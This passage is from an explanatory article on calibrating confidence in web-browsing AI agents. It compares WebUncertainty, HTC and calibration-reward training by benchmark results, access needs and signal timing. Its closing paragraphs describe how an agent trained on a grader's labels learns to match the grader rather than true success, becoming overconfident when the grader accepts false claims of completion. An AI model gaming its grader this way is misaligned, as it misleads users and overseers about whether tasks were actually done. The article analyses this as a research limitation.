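| AgentOccam | 43.1% | 38.4% | 64.3% | 58.9% |
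| WebUncertainty | 46.9% | 40.1% | 65.9% | 63.6% |

On WebVoyager with GPT-4-Turbo, WebUncertainty's lead over AgentOccam amounts to two tasks. With Qwen-Max, it amounts to six.

More search is unlikely to explain all of the gain. WebPilot took 804 seconds per WebVoyager task with Qwen-Max, while WebUncertainty took 351 and succeeded more often. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested a version of WebUncertainty with ordinary tree search and no action uncertainty. The success rate fell from 63.6% to 54.3% on WebVoyager and from 40.1% to 36.7% on WebArena. Each difference is small enough that it could plausibly be due to chance, but both are in the same direction.

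The results also don't show that the agent was better calibrated, because *WebUncertainty* reports success rates but no measure of calibration. It lists dependence on the underlying model's calibration as a limitation. The comparison with ordinary tree search doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence scores, because removing action uncertainty also removes the special penalties and the rule for proposing new actions. A better control would keep the penalties and the rule but shuffle the scores among the candidate actions and steps. If the success rate stayed the same, the penalties and the rule would explain the advantage over ordinary tree search.

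Tree search is also limited on real sites because some actions can't be undone. It tries actions and abandons branches that look bad, which works for menus and filters but not for buying a nonrefundable ticket.

### Access, timing and realistic tests

The remedies suit different users, because they need different access to the model and produce their signals at different times.

| Remedy | Access needed | When the signal arrives | Most realistic test |
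|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration rewards (Xuan and colleagues) | Model weights | With the answer | Live search, models up to 7B |
| Step-by-step confidence (Hathidara) | Model weights | With each action, before it takes effect | Simulated shop and text games, models up to 14B |
| HTC (Zhang and colleagues) | Token probabilities | After the run | GAIA, GPT-4.1 and other models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Doubt-guided search (*WebUncertainty*) | Text output only | Before and during the choice of actions | 129 tasks on real sites, GPT-4-Turbo and Qwen-Max |

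None of these experiments used a frontier model from late 2026. Only WebUncertainty had agents carry out tasks on real websites, and it did not measure calibration. The training methods may work on much larger models, but testing this requires access to the weights, which only the developer has for most closed models.

A company that builds on a closed model has fewer choices. It can rescale stated confidence using past outcomes, which corrects the average confidence but not the ranking of answers by confidence. It can also have the agent retry a search when confidence is low, compare several predictions of where to click before clicking, or ask the user for missing details. HTC is an option only if the model's developer provides token probabilities.

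For purchases, HTC would have to score the run before payment, for example while the agent pauses at the checkout page. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best possible forecast can only improve, on average, as more of the run becomes available. They suggest early warnings from unfinished runs as a next step but have not tested them.

Both training and correction also depend on correct labels. An agent trained with the Brier reward earns the most by stating the probability that the grader will mark the run as a success, which may differ from the probability that the run succeeded. If the grader accepts false claims of completion, the agent will learn to be overconfident. A grader that is too strict can make it underconfident. The live-site verifier that Rosset and colleagues built rejected about a third of successful runs and passed between 1% and 8% of failed ones. If an agent succeeded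 80% of the time and became perfectly calibrated to that verifier's labels, its average stated confidence would be about 54%.
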